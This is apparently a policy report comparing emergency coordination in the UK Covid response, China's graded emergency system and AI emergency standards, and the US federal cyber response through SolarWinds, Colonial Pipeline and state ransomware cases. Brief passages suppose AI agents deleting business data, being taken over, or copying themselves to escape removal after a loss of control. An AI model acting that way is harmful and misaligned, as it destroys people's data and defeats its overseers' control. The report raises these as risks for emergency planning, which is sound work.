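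Nobody at the centre of government could correct this. The Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat coordinated emergency plans, but each department managed its own risks. A committee of ministers that had overseen preparations across government last met in February 2017, and the government dissolved it in July 2019. This left the health department responsible for a problem that would soon involve schools, borders, policing and the economy, much like its American counterpart, HHS, even though the British cabinet could have given it whatever authority it needed.

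The government had also rehearsed for a pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza outbreak in 2016. The exercise exposed serious weaknesses, but only eight of the 42 local resilience forums took part, according to The MJ, a magazine for council managers. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not see the 22 recommendations, some of which concerned how councils would cope with large numbers of deaths. Councils could not read the conclusions until 2020, when the central government published them while facing a legal challenge, according to openDemocracy. Another exercise, Alice, was based on a coronavirus outbreak. It had no local input, and the association did not know it had taken place.

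### What reached local bodies

Local bodies were also poorly coordinated. Each English council with public health duties employs a director of public health, a specialist who knows the area's population and its health problems. Hallett found that the resilience forums did not routinely invite these directors, who sat instead on separate health partnerships covering different areas from the forums. The ministry responsible for local government sent advisers to the forums, but it did not lead the forums or check that their members met their legal duties.

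Once the pandemic began, information moved mostly from central to local government. The MJ's *Local areas left in the dark by government* describes a leaked interim review in which local officials complained that the central government was "broadcasting" to them and withholding important intelligence. The mayors of large cities made similar complaints to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. In early 2020, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, asked to attend COBR, but officials refused because they did not want to favour one mayor over the others. Khan was admitted from March 16, and the only other mayor to attend was Steve Rotheram of the Liverpool City Region, at one meeting in October. Andy Burnham, the mayor of Greater Manchester, said that the government had put a large testing site at Manchester Airport without asking local leaders, who could have suggested somewhere more central. Mayors often learned from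 the news about decisions their own staff would have to carry out.

The Local Government Association believes that this made the schemes for tracing contacts and protecting vulnerable people worse than they needed to be. The association is an interested party, but Johnson conceded that communication with local authorities had been poorer than he would have liked. Communication improved later, when the ministry began to hold regular meetings.

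The Scottish Government made the same mistake. Several councils said it had given them little or no say over restrictions in their own areas, and the Inquiry found that it regularly failed to consult them or give them enough notice, even after the first months, when it had time to do both. The Welsh Government did better, partly because council leaders could easily reach its ministers, though Welsh councils also complained of short notice.

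### Four governments

The four governments acted together until the national lockdown of March 23. From May, they eased restrictions at different speeds. Johnson thought the differences confused the public. The first ministers of the devolved governments replied that the virus was spreading differently in each nation and that they were using their powers as the law intended.

The four governments had few chances to settle the argument. Invitations to COBR often arrived less than 24 hours before a meeting, and several first ministers thought that the UK government had already made its decisions by then. COBR did not meet at all between May 11 and September 21, 2020, while all four governments were deciding how to reopen. In April, Mark Drakeford, the first minister of Wales, asked for weekly meetings. The UK ministers responsible for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland feared that these could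 become a step towards federalism, and Johnson avoided regular meetings with the first ministers partly because he thought they would make the country look like "a kind of mini EU". The calls that followed were irregular at first, and Michael Gove, a senior minister, chaired them in Johnson's place. Most participants found them useful and courteous, but Gove could not commit the prime minister to anything.

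Specialists cooperated much more easily. The chief medical officers of the four nations had met about 274 times by February 2022, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, could not recall a significant disagreement among them. The four health ministers also spoke every week and trusted one another. Both groups shared a subject and had less reason to compete in public.

### The recommendations and the government's reply

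Hallett's first report made ten recommendations and the second, in November 2025, made 19. The government has accepted most of them at least "broadly", but its answers on coordination are weaker than that word suggests. The main sources for those answers are UK Government (2026) and, for the independent body, Markson (2025), *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

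| What the Inquiry recommended | Government's position |
|---|---|
| Stop relying on a lead department in emergencies that affect the whole system | A Cabinet Office taskforce would coordinate a long crisis; lead departments still exist |
| Create an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness | Ministers avoided this one, which Hallett had called the most important of the first ten |
| Hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise every three years and publish the findings within three months | Exercise Pegasus ran in autumn 2025; the government promised a report for winter 2026 |
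| Invite the devolved governments to COBR as standard practice | Agreed, but the chair decides case by case |
| Set up a regular meeting of all four heads of government once COBR steps back | Agreed that a structure is needed; the four governments would settle who attends during the crisis |
| Review the Civil Contingencies Act, including its emergency powers | Agreed; review due by March 2027 |
| Build one website with the rules for every area | Declined in favour of several existing sites |

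The case-by-case rule for COBR leaves the devolved governments roughly where they were in 2020, since they were invited then. Local government fared worse, because the government's paper covers only the Inquiry's 19 numbered recommendations. The Inquiry also urged each of the four governments to meet regularly with local leaders from the start of a pandemic, but this was not one of the 19.

Pegasus was the largest pandemic exercise the UK has held, and it tested parts of the new taskforce with officials from the devolved governments. It is the best evidence so far on whether the reforms work, but the government's full account of it is only now due, more than a year after the main phases. The government can fairly point out that a final phase, on recovery, was planned for 2026.

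### How China grades an emergency

China's Emergency Response Law sorts most emergencies into four grades. Under the national plan, the grade determines which level of government normally directs the response. The thresholds for each grade vary with the type of event. The thresholds for workplace accidents, which count injuries and financial losses as well as deaths, give an idea of the scale.

| Grade | Deaths in a workplace accident | Who normally directs the response |
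|---|---|---|
| Especially serious | 30 or more | Province, with national leaders stepping in if it cannot cope |
| Serious | 10 to 29 | Province |
| Fairly serious | 3 to 9 | City |
| Ordinary | Fewer than 3 | County |

Whatever the grade, the county where the event happens must act at once and report to the level above, or to a higher level if necessary. In China, command is supposed to move up as the event gets worse, without the request for help that an American governor has to make. A higher government can also take over whenever it chooses. The law divides the work into four phases: prevention, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery.

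### What the Chinese plans say about AI

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) traces how AI entered China's emergency planning. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" among the subjects that need wide monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That April, at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

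China sets out the details in technical standards. In September 2025 the national standards committee TC260 issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. The guidelines divide incidents into ten categories, including cyberattacks that use AI and tampering with a model, and into four levels of severity. They follow the same four phases as the Emergency Response Law and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The committee also updated its broader safety framework that month, adding the prevention of loss of control to its principles. Both documents are non-binding guidance.

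Zhang and colleagues argue that these measures are a good foundation but that China still does little to prepare for the worst cases. Companies must register public AI services and pass a safety assessment before release, but the 31 risks in the current standard mostly concern banned content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices, individual rights and reliability. An early draft from February 2024 also told developers to watch for models that could copy themselves or help make biological weapons. The paper recommends mandatory tests for such abilities, and published policies that commit companies in advance to specific safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous threshold. Companies do little of this voluntarily, and one survey cited in the paper found that three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations.

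The proposals would leave much of the response unsettled. Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. For the response phase, they suggest cutting off access to a dangerous model, asking data centres to withhold computing power from one that is spreading, and calling in outside experts, but they do not assign these jobs to a county, a province or a national ministry. China's grades, like American disaster aid, rest on the assumption that an emergency has a location. If an AI service used in every province failed, the province where the company is registered could end up responsible for harm mostly elsewhere, although the national internet regulator would be the more natural leader.

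China's emergency plans for AI came closest to a live test in early 2026, when Chinese companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can operate a user's computer. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that others could take control of the agent. In March the national cyber response centre warned that it might misread instructions and delete emails or important business data. Reuters reported that month that the authorities had also warned state-owned firms and government agencies against using it. The central government showed that it could identify a risky product and restrict its use across the public sector within weeks. But nobody had to treat casualties, restore a failed service or decide which level of government was in command, so the graded response to an AI incident remains untested.

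### Speed, bad news and local conditions

China's record with other disasters shows how quickly a strong central government can act. On January 20, 2020, officials publicly confirmed that the new coronavirus was spreading between people, and three days later they sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. Other provinces then sent more than 42,000 medical workers to the region. An American president could not have ordered the lockdown or the deployment.

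The British government also had the power to act for a whole nation at once, but it acted late. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's summary of its second report, describes the response of all four governments as "too little, too late". Modelling for the Inquiry suggests that locking down a week earlier, around March 16, would have reduced deaths in England by July by about 23,000. That figure is uncertain because many people may have stayed at home before any order, as Americans did. Still, the San Francisco Bay Area closed a week before London. The devolved governments could have moved first under their own powers, but they relied too much on the UK government to lead. A single government's timing applies to everyone, whether early or late, but when several governments act separately, some will usually act early.

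Central control has a worse record of getting bad news reported. In Wuhan, police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang on January 3, 2020, for warning colleagues about the disease. The city's mayor later said on state television that a local government could release such information only with permission from above. During the floods in Zhengzhou in July 2021, the city raised its response to the highest level only after repeated red warnings from forecasters. The central government's own investigation found that officials there had at various stages concealed 139 of the city's 380 dead and missing. The grading system may encourage concealment, because a higher death toll brings in more senior investigators. China has since tightened its reporting rules. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report larger cyber incidents, and other network operators have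 had four, though these deadlines help only if operators report honestly.

Britain had a milder form of the problem among officials close to the prime minister. The Inquiry found that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, gave Downing Street unjustified assurances that the health department was managing the crisis, which hid the need for more action. Hancock denied misleading colleagues. The American system produced late and messy data, but states published their own figures, and volunteers could add them up without permission from Washington.

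The federal system is better suited, at least in principle, to fitting the response to local conditions. Kansas counties could choose their own mask rules, while Burnham could not choose a testing site. China's insistence on eliminating the virus left residents of Shanghai, one of its richest cities, short of food during a two-month lockdown in 2022. Local knowledge would matter less in stopping a faulty AI model, because the software is the same everywhere and one national order to withdraw it would work better than fifty separate ones. But it would matter a great deal in deciding which hospitals or water plants needed help while the model was off.

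### How ready other countries are

The broadest comparison of governments' readiness for AI risks is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and a Cambridge researcher helped lead the project. The team assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 2026. Most countries had institutions responsible for AI, but fewer than 30% (at most seven) had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The team also found marked gaps in emergency response, learning from past incidents and cross-border exercises.

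The team warns against reading its work as a ranking. Public documents can show that a country has a reporting rule or a plan, but not whether anyone would follow it. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which also relied on public information, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second among 195 countries for epidemic preparedness. A year later both had some of the world's highest COVID-19 death tolls.

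## The federal cyber response plan in SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline

The federal government has had a standing division of work for responding to cyberattacks since 2016, and agencies have used it in real emergencies. In 2020, by contrast, the lead agency named in the federal pandemic plan was replaced within a week. Officials would probably turn to the cyber plan first in an AI incident, because many AI failures would be reported to them as computer problems.

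### Three lead agencies

The division of work comes from the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) on cyber incidents, known as PPD-41, which President Obama signed that July. The directive covers any event on a computer network that endangers computers, the infrastructure they control or the information they hold. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to the public's health, safety, civil liberties or confidence.

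In every cyber incident, federal agencies do three jobs at the same time:

- **Threat response** is the pursuit of the attacker. The FBI leads it, collecting evidence, working out who is responsible and disrupting their operations.
- **Asset response** is help for the victim. CISA leads it, giving technical help to restore systems and looking for others with the same weakness. (PPD-41 gave this job to an office in the Department of Homeland Security that became part of CISA in 2018.)
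- **Intelligence support** falls to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which assembles what the intelligence agencies know about the threat.

A federal agency that is a victim also has to keep its services running. When the victim is a company, the government generally leaves that work to the company.

The FBI's need to preserve evidence can delay CISA's repairs. Under PPD-41, the agencies are supposed to balance the investigation against public safety and a quick return to normal, but the directive does not rank these aims. Federal responders also generally let the victim decide when to tell other companies and the public. This is reasonable for a retailer that has lost its own data, but it would be a problem if an AI company's faulty model were running in hospitals, because the company would generally decide when to warn them.

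Agencies grade incidents on a six-step scale. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, an article for Newsweek, explains the levels in plain terms:

| Level | Colour | Expected harm | What the level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant | Routine handling |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to spread beyond the victim | Routine handling |
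| 2 | Yellow | Possible wider consequences | Parts of the national plan may apply |
| 3 | Orange | Measurable harm to national security, public safety or the economy | Significant incident; agencies may form a joint group |
| 4 | Red | Severe, with significant consequences | As level 3 |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, stable government or American lives | As level 3 |

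The scale measures harm and ignores the cause, so it would work for an AI failure. It has no numerical thresholds, so agencies have to agree on a level by discussion. They do this in the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee that also sets policy during a significant incident. *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) gave the chair to the president's cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor". John Bolton, then national security adviser, abolished the coordinator's post in 2018.

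Agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a significant incident. The Cyber Response Group or either of the National Security Council's two senior committees can order one, or two agencies that normally sit on the Cyber Response Group can request it. A group must form if a significant incident hits a company that the secretary of homeland security has listed as an operator whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

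The three lead agencies normally belong to the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, along with the department responsible for each affected industry, such as the Energy Department for electricity. States, cities and companies may join if the case requires it. Members agree on objectives, but each agency keeps control of its own staff and powers, and disputes go to the Cyber Response Group. The arrangement resembles a unified command at an oil spill, except that a state whose water plant is down can take part only if the federal members invite it.

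PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident does not require an attacker, and the directive's opening lines mention malfunction and human error alongside malicious activity. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's records by mistake, that would qualify. Medical software that ran normally but recommended the wrong dose is a harder case, because the computers would be working as designed. The FBI's role assumes a culprit, so the bureau would have little to do in a pure accident. If people lost control of an AI system, the FBI would have something to pursue but possibly nobody to charge.

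### The draft update of December 2024

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016, sets out how to carry out PPD-41. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) is a draft replacement. It divides the response into two phases, detection and response, and lists the main decisions in each and who makes them. For example, CISA decides whether to bring companies together through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with technology and infrastructure firms. If agencies cannot agree on an incident's severity, the National Security Council decides. CISA also promised to revise the plan regularly, after leaving the first version unchanged for eight years.

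One stated aim of the updated draft plan was to give bodies outside the federal government a clearer way to take part, as Nextgov/FCW's *CISA issues updated draft of national cyber incident response plan* (2024) reported. Companies gained more from this than states did. The draft lets states send their own cyber teams and lets governors use the National Guard, but it offers "no one-size-fits-all solution" for how states and federal agencies should work together, because states organise their cyber response differently. The plan remains voluntary for anyone outside the federal government.

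The plan also covers only the affected computer systems. If a cyberattack cuts off a city's water, a separate coordination group, organised under the general emergency rules that FEMA uses, handles the effects on people and buildings. The mayor might have to deal with one federal group about the pumps' software and another about bottled water. HHS and FEMA had a similar arrangement in the Crimson Contagion exercise, and states did not know where to send their requests.

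CISA took public comments on the draft until February 14, 2025, but has not adopted it, so the 2016 plan remains the official one. Matthews was still describing the newer plan as a draft in late 2026. Parts of the draft are already out of date. For example, it relies on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts, to study major incidents afterwards, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

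### What CISA can and cannot order

CISA's power to give orders depends on who owns the network.

| Network owner | What CISA can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian agencies | Issue binding directives, such as an order to disconnect a product | Direct the military or the intelligence agencies, which defend their own networks |
| States and cities | Share warnings, scan for weaknesses, and send experts on request | Order them to fix, shut down or report anything |
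| Companies | Offer the same help; subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable systems | Order them to repair a system or withdraw a product |

*CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) describes a June 2026 directive that required federal civilian agencies to fix software flaws by deadlines based on risk. For the companies that run critical infrastructure, which face the same flaws, CISA instead planned discussions about their priorities, according to The Record's *CISA to transform how it assesses cyber vulnerabilities and risks, Andersen says*.

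In an AI incident, CISA could probably order every federal civilian agency to disconnect a dangerous model within a day. It could only advise a hospital chain or a city to do the same, and it could not make the developer switch the model off.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks and so has access to most of what is on them. Hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company and hid a back door in Orion updates, which about 18,000 customers installed, starting in the spring of 2020. The hackers used it to get further into the networks of roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, including the Treasury and the Justice Department.

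FireEye, a private security firm, discovered the operation after noticing that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account, and traced the intruder back to Orion. It disclosed its own breach on December 8, 2020, and the back door on December 13. The government's intrusion detection system, which looks mainly for known methods of attack, had not spotted it.

CISA acted the same day, ordering civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion and report back by noon on December 14. On December 16 the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that they had formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, with support from the National Security Agency. By then, FireEye, Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy had taken one of the most useful steps. The back door worked by contacting a particular web address, and the companies took over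 that address and made it send back a signal that shut the back door down. This did not remove hackers who had already moved deeper into a network.

States and cities had to work out for themselves whether they were exposed. SolarWinds wrote to about 33,000 Orion customers. CISA published an alert on December 17 warning of a "grave risk" to governments at every level, and MS-ISAC, the warning network for state and local governments, passed on the technical details. To act on these warnings, officials had to know that a department ran Orion, find out which version it had, and then search for signs that anyone had used the back door. Small governments often lack the records needed for that search.

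Outsiders identified some victims because the back door encoded part of the victim's network name in its internet requests, and researchers could decode some of these names. On December 18 Reuters used such records to identify Pima County, Arizona, as a victim. The county's chief information officer said staff had already taken the software offline on federal advice and investigators had found no further breach. Within days, *The Wall Street Journal* identified California's Department of State Hospitals in the same way.

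The coordination group had no overall leader. In February 2021 the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, wrote to the heads of the four agencies, complaining that the response was disorganised and urging them to choose a leader. The White House replied that Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, was already in charge.

In January 2022, GAO published a review of the federal responses to SolarWinds and to an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers that became public in March 2021. Agencies told GAO that working with private companies had made the response more efficient and that having one central forum had improved coordination. The agencies also reported that sharing information with each other was often slow and difficult, and that some had kept too few records to reconstruct what the hackers had done. These are largely the views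 of agencies that took part, and GAO concentrated on the federal side, so the report is a poor guide to how states fared.

In the Exchange case, the government invited private companies into the coordination group for the first time. In April 2021 the FBI, with a court's permission, also removed hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned servers in the United States without telling the owners first. This may be the most useful precedent for dealing with a runaway AI agent on machines whose owners do not know it is there. But the FBI was deleting known files from servers it had already located. An agent that copied itself elsewhere during the operation would be much harder to remove, and a warrant for the original machines might not cover the new ones.

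A faulty AI model could reach thousands of organisations through a trusted supplier, much as the tainted SolarWinds update did. State and federal officials would have to ask the supplier who its customers were. SolarWinds was otherwise an easy test of the federal plan. The hackers' aim was to read other people's files, which they did quietly. Nobody lost water, power or medical care, so governors and emergency managers had little to do.

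### Colonial Pipeline

The Colonial Pipeline carries fuel from Texas to New Jersey and supplies about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on May 7, 2021, a control room employee found a ransom note on a computer. A supervisor ordered the pipeline shut, and by 6:10 a.m. staff had stopped all 5,500 miles of it.

The criminal group DarkSide had entered Colonial's business network through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached the equipment that runs the pipeline. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told senators that the company had stopped the line to keep the malware from getting that far. News reports said the attack had also affected the billing system, so the company could not easily have charged for the fuel it delivered. No government official took part in the decision to close the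 line, and the company did not need approval. Blount also decided to pay the ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered roughly half of it.

Colonial called the FBI that morning, and the FBI brought in CISA the same day. PPD-41 requires the first agency that learns of an incident to tell the others quickly, and the FBI did. But on May 11, four days after the attack, CISA was still waiting for technical information that could help it protect other companies. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told a Senate committee that day that Colonial had not contacted CISA directly, and that he did not think it would have done so without the FBI.

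The FBI and CISA both had clear jobs under the cyber plan, but neither could do much about the fuel shortage. Three departments had some claim to lead on fuel. Homeland Security oversaw pipeline security through the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the Transportation Department regulated pipeline safety, and the Energy Department knew the fuel market. Federal policy treats pipelines as transport, but over the first weekend the White House chose the Energy Department to lead. The choice was sensible because the shortage was the main danger to the public, but nobody had made it before the attack.

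The federal government helped mostly by suspending rules. On May 9 the Transportation Department relaxed the limits on drivers' hours for fuel deliveries in 17 states and Washington, DC. From May 11 the Environmental Protection Agency let filling stations sell petrol that did not meet local air pollution standards, and by the next day its waivers covered 12 states and Washington. Homeland Security allowed some foreign ships to carry fuel between American ports, which the law normally forbids.

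Governors used their own powers to declare emergencies. Roy Cooper of North Carolina did so on May 10, and the governors of Georgia, Virginia and Florida followed on May 11. The declarations eased state limits on trucks and banned price gouging, and Georgia also suspended its fuel tax.

Drivers made the shortage much worse by filling their tanks and spare containers. At the peak, roughly seven in ten stations in North Carolina had no petrol, according to GasBuddy, a price-tracking app. Stations also ran out in parts of Florida, although that state gets most of its fuel by sea. The pipeline normally moves about 100 million gallons a day, far more than extra truck trips could replace, so the waivers can have helped only a little. The shortage began to ease after Colonial restarted the line on the evening of May 12 and resumed normal operations on May 15.

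The length of the shutdown depended partly on Colonial's preparation. In 2022 the Transportation Department's pipeline regulator proposed fining the company nearly $1 million, alleging that it had not planned adequately for shutting down and restarting the line by hand and that this had contributed to the national disruption. An AI incident could expose a similar weakness, for example in a hospital that schedules with an AI system and no longer has staff who can do the work without it.

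TSA, which had relied on voluntary security guidelines for pipelines, also began issuing mandatory rules. On May 28, three weeks after the attack, it ordered operators of the most important pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours and to keep a cybersecurity coordinator on call around the clock. In July it required specific protections and a recovery plan. Companies complained that the July order was too rigid, and a year later TSA rewrote it to set goals and let operators choose how to meet them. By then it had also extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours.

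TSA could move this quickly because Congress had already authorized it to issue emergency security orders to transport operators. Regulators without that authority had to wait for legislation.

### The reporting law and its missing rule

Congress passed a general reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in March 2022. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), critical infrastructure operators will have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA will be able to demand information from those that do not report, and issue a subpoena if they refuse.

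None of this applies until CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA has already missed the deadline Congress set. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, according to *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), a post by the email security company Paubox. It was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). CISA has meanwhile added questions about attackers' methods to its existing reporting form.

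Who must report is still undecided. A 2024 proposal would have covered about 316,000 organisations, which many industry groups thought was far too many. The final rule might or might not cover a large AI company. Even if it did, the company would have to report only cyber incidents, so it could argue that it need not report a model failure that involved no breach or loss of service.

Seventy-two hours is also a long time in a fast-moving emergency. Had the rule been in force in 2021, Colonial could have waited until the morning of May 10, the day North Carolina declared its emergency, to report the attack. Only its ransom payment on May 8 would have required an earlier report, by May 9. CIRCIA would help more in cases like SolarWinds, where the harm built up over months and CISA needed reports from many victims to see how far it had spread.

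Voluntary sharing depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack with each other or the government, and it exempts what they share from public records requests. Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and revived it that November with a short extension. Associations of infrastructure operators are now asking for a ten-year extension (Geller 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). The law was written for evidence of attacks, such as a malicious file or web address. It is much less clear that it would protect a company that shared evidence of its own AI system behaving dangerously.

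### CISA in late 2026

CISA would respond to the next emergency with far fewer people. Matishak and Smalley (2026), in *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*, report that it has lost more than 1,000 staff, a third of its workforce, during President Trump's second term. Republicans had accused it of suppressing conservative views in its earlier election disinformation work. In April 2026 the White House asked Congress for a further cut of about $707 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The cuts would fall on election security, work against disinformation, and external engagement. Cutting external engagement is a risk for states and cities, because CISA cannot give them orders and depends on them choosing to call.

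The agency has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. Nick Andersen has led it in an acting role since February 2026. His legal time limit in that role expired on September 24, but he stayed in charge through an administrative manoeuvre. On November 9 Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, and the nomination restarted Andersen's time limit. If the Senate does not vote before it adjourns, Trump will have to resubmit the nomination to a Senate with a Democratic majority. Andersen is well liked, and members of both parties want steady leadership at the agency.

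CISA has spent the autumn deciding how to use its remaining staff. In October it published a strategy to 2030, built around the words "defend, harden, prevail", and began checking whether it has the capabilities to carry it out (Starks, 2026, *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*). The review of its services will take a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

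In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* that the agency's internal guidance on handling major threats sets out what senior officials need to know about major risks, the country's preparedness and CISA's own ability to respond. The guidance borrows language from military and intelligence planning. Geller (2026), writing the same month in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*, describes a November 2 memo in which Andersen gave agency leaders their goals for the 2027 fiscal year. The goals include understanding how one kind of infrastructure depends on another, disrupting serious threats and reducing weaknesses that many systems share.

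Better information for senior officials would have helped in both 2020 and 2021. But these instructions are for CISA's own staff, so CISA cannot use them to assign work to the FBI or the Energy Department, or to tell a governor's office whom to call. A finished national plan could at least set out those assignments and contacts.

CISA also has little money to help victims. The Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which Congress created in 2021, can pay for help to federal, state, local and private victims of a cyber incident. To open it, the secretary of homeland security must consult the National Cyber Director, a White House adviser, then declare a significant incident and find that other resources are not enough. The director's post has since become vacant. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it. Congress gave the fund $100 million over five years. FEMA spent more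 than twice that on Project Air Bridge, which flew in medical supplies for three months in 2020.

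## Cyberattacks on states and cities, 2018 to 2025

The federal cyber plan mainly assigns roles to federal agencies. When hackers attack a state department or a city hall, the victim is also the government that residents would normally turn to for help. It has to repair its systems, keep services running and bring in outsiders in the same few days.

Four attacks between 2018 and 2025 show how states and cities have coordinated their responses. All four used ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. None of the victims is known to have paid.

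### Colorado, 2018

On Sunday, February 18, 2018, a technician in the Colorado governor's technology office set up a server for the state's transportation department. The server was meant to run for only a couple of weeks, so the technician left off the usual security controls. Attackers found it the same day and guessed its password after about 40,000 attempts. Early on February 21 they released ransomware called SamSam, which eventually affected about half of the department's computers.

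The department told employees to switch off their machines. The office phones, which ran over the internet, stopped working too, and staff could not process the $100 million the department paid employees and suppliers each month. Traffic cameras and alerts kept working because they ran on a separate network. The state had completed a new backup system the year before, so Deborah Blyth, its chief information security officer, never considered paying the ransom.

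By February 28 Blyth's team had restored the network and gone home. The next morning they found the ransomware spreading again. They had searched only for SamSam, and the attackers had left other tools behind. Blyth called the state's emergency management office, and Governor John Hickenlooper declared an emergency, the first any state had declared over a cyberattack. Blyth later said the main reason for the declaration was to get the National Guard's cyber specialists, The Colorado Sun reported.

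About six Guard members arrived the next day, in plain clothes to avoid seeming to take over. On March 3 the transportation department, the technology office and the state's emergency management division formed a unified command. Michael Willis, the emergency management director, ran a daily meeting where each group reported its progress. The Guard wrote the priorities on butcher paper taped to the wall, and took over shifts from staff who had been working 18-hour days. Emergency managers brought in pallets of water and made everyone badge in and out so they knew how many people needed meals. At the peak about 130 people a day were working on the response, including staff from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA and private firms.

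The new structure worked quickly. Responders contained the attack by March 8 and cleared it from the network a day later, according to Cyberkraft's *Colorado DOT Lessons Learned from 2018 Ransomware Attacks* (2022), which reprints text from the state's after-action report. The Guard then left. About a month after the first attack, 80% of the department's systems were back. The response cost $1.7 million in overtime, meals and equipment, not counting the security improvements that followed.

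Colorado had a cyber response plan and used it. But staff had not rehearsed it often enough, and it gave them no systematic way to handle a worsening attack, according to the summary in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Planning in place, availability of offline backups, and coordination* (2019). For more than a week, technicians handled the attack as a technical problem because nothing in the plan told them when to treat it as an emergency. Blyth wished they had called the emergency managers a week sooner. *How to Analyze Your Resilience*, a set of slides about the response, also recommends forming the unified command and defining each contractor's role earlier. Another avoidable delay came when responders had to redraw the department's network diagrams from memory because the ransomware had encrypted them.

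### Texas, 2019

On the morning of Friday, August 16, 2019, ransomware hit 22 local governments in Texas within hours of each other. Most were small towns. They shared an outside IT contractor, and the attackers had taken over the software it used to manage its customers' computers remotely. The attackers demanded $2.5 million to unlock all the systems. In Borger, a city of about 13,000 in the Texas Panhandle, officials could not issue birth or death certificates or accept utility payments.

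Governor Greg Abbott raised the state's operations centre to its second-highest level of readiness that day, and Texas became one of the first states after Colorado to declare an emergency over a cyberattack. The Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, led the response. The Texas National Guard, the state police, the emergency management division and a cyber team from the Texas A&M University System sent people, as did the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. They went first to the worst-hit places. By the fourth day they had visited all 22 local governments, and within a week they had cleared every site to start rebuilding. Some towns took longer to return to normal. The costs fell on the state and on each local government separately, so there is no single figure to compare with Colorado's.

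Officials elsewhere often cite Texas as a success, mainly because of its preparation. The state already had a contract with a private security firm and an incident plan that put its technology agency in charge, so it did not spend the first days negotiating a price or choosing a leader. Texas sent teams into the field within hours, whereas Colorado took ten days to go from the first attack to a unified command.

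Texas also had an easier problem than one might expect with 22 victims. All had been attacked in the same way through the same contractor, so what responders learned in one town helped them in the next. Most of the networks were small, and all the victims were under one governor and one plan. The federal agencies that sent help had no comparable emergency elsewhere that week.

### St. Paul, 2025

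*Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident* (City of Saint Paul, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the attack on St. Paul, Minnesota. On Friday, July 25, 2025, security software at the city's water utility detected odd behaviour on a backup server. Staff disabled the accounts involved, isolated the affected servers and hired a private incident response firm, Moxfive, the next day. On Monday the attackers tried to encrypt the city's servers. The city then shut down its entire network and opened its emergency operations centre. Interlock, a ransomware group that CISA had publicly warned about on July 22, later claimed the attack.

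On July 29 St. Paul Mayor Melvin Carter declared a local emergency and Governor Tim Walz sent in the National Guard. The city council extended the emergency for 90 days on August 1. Ramsey County, which includes St. Paul, declared its own emergency on August 5 so it could ask for more state and federal help. Jaime Wascalus, the city's technology director, served as incident commander. Moxfive led the forensic work, the FBI ran the criminal investigation, and CISA supplied intelligence about the attackers' methods.

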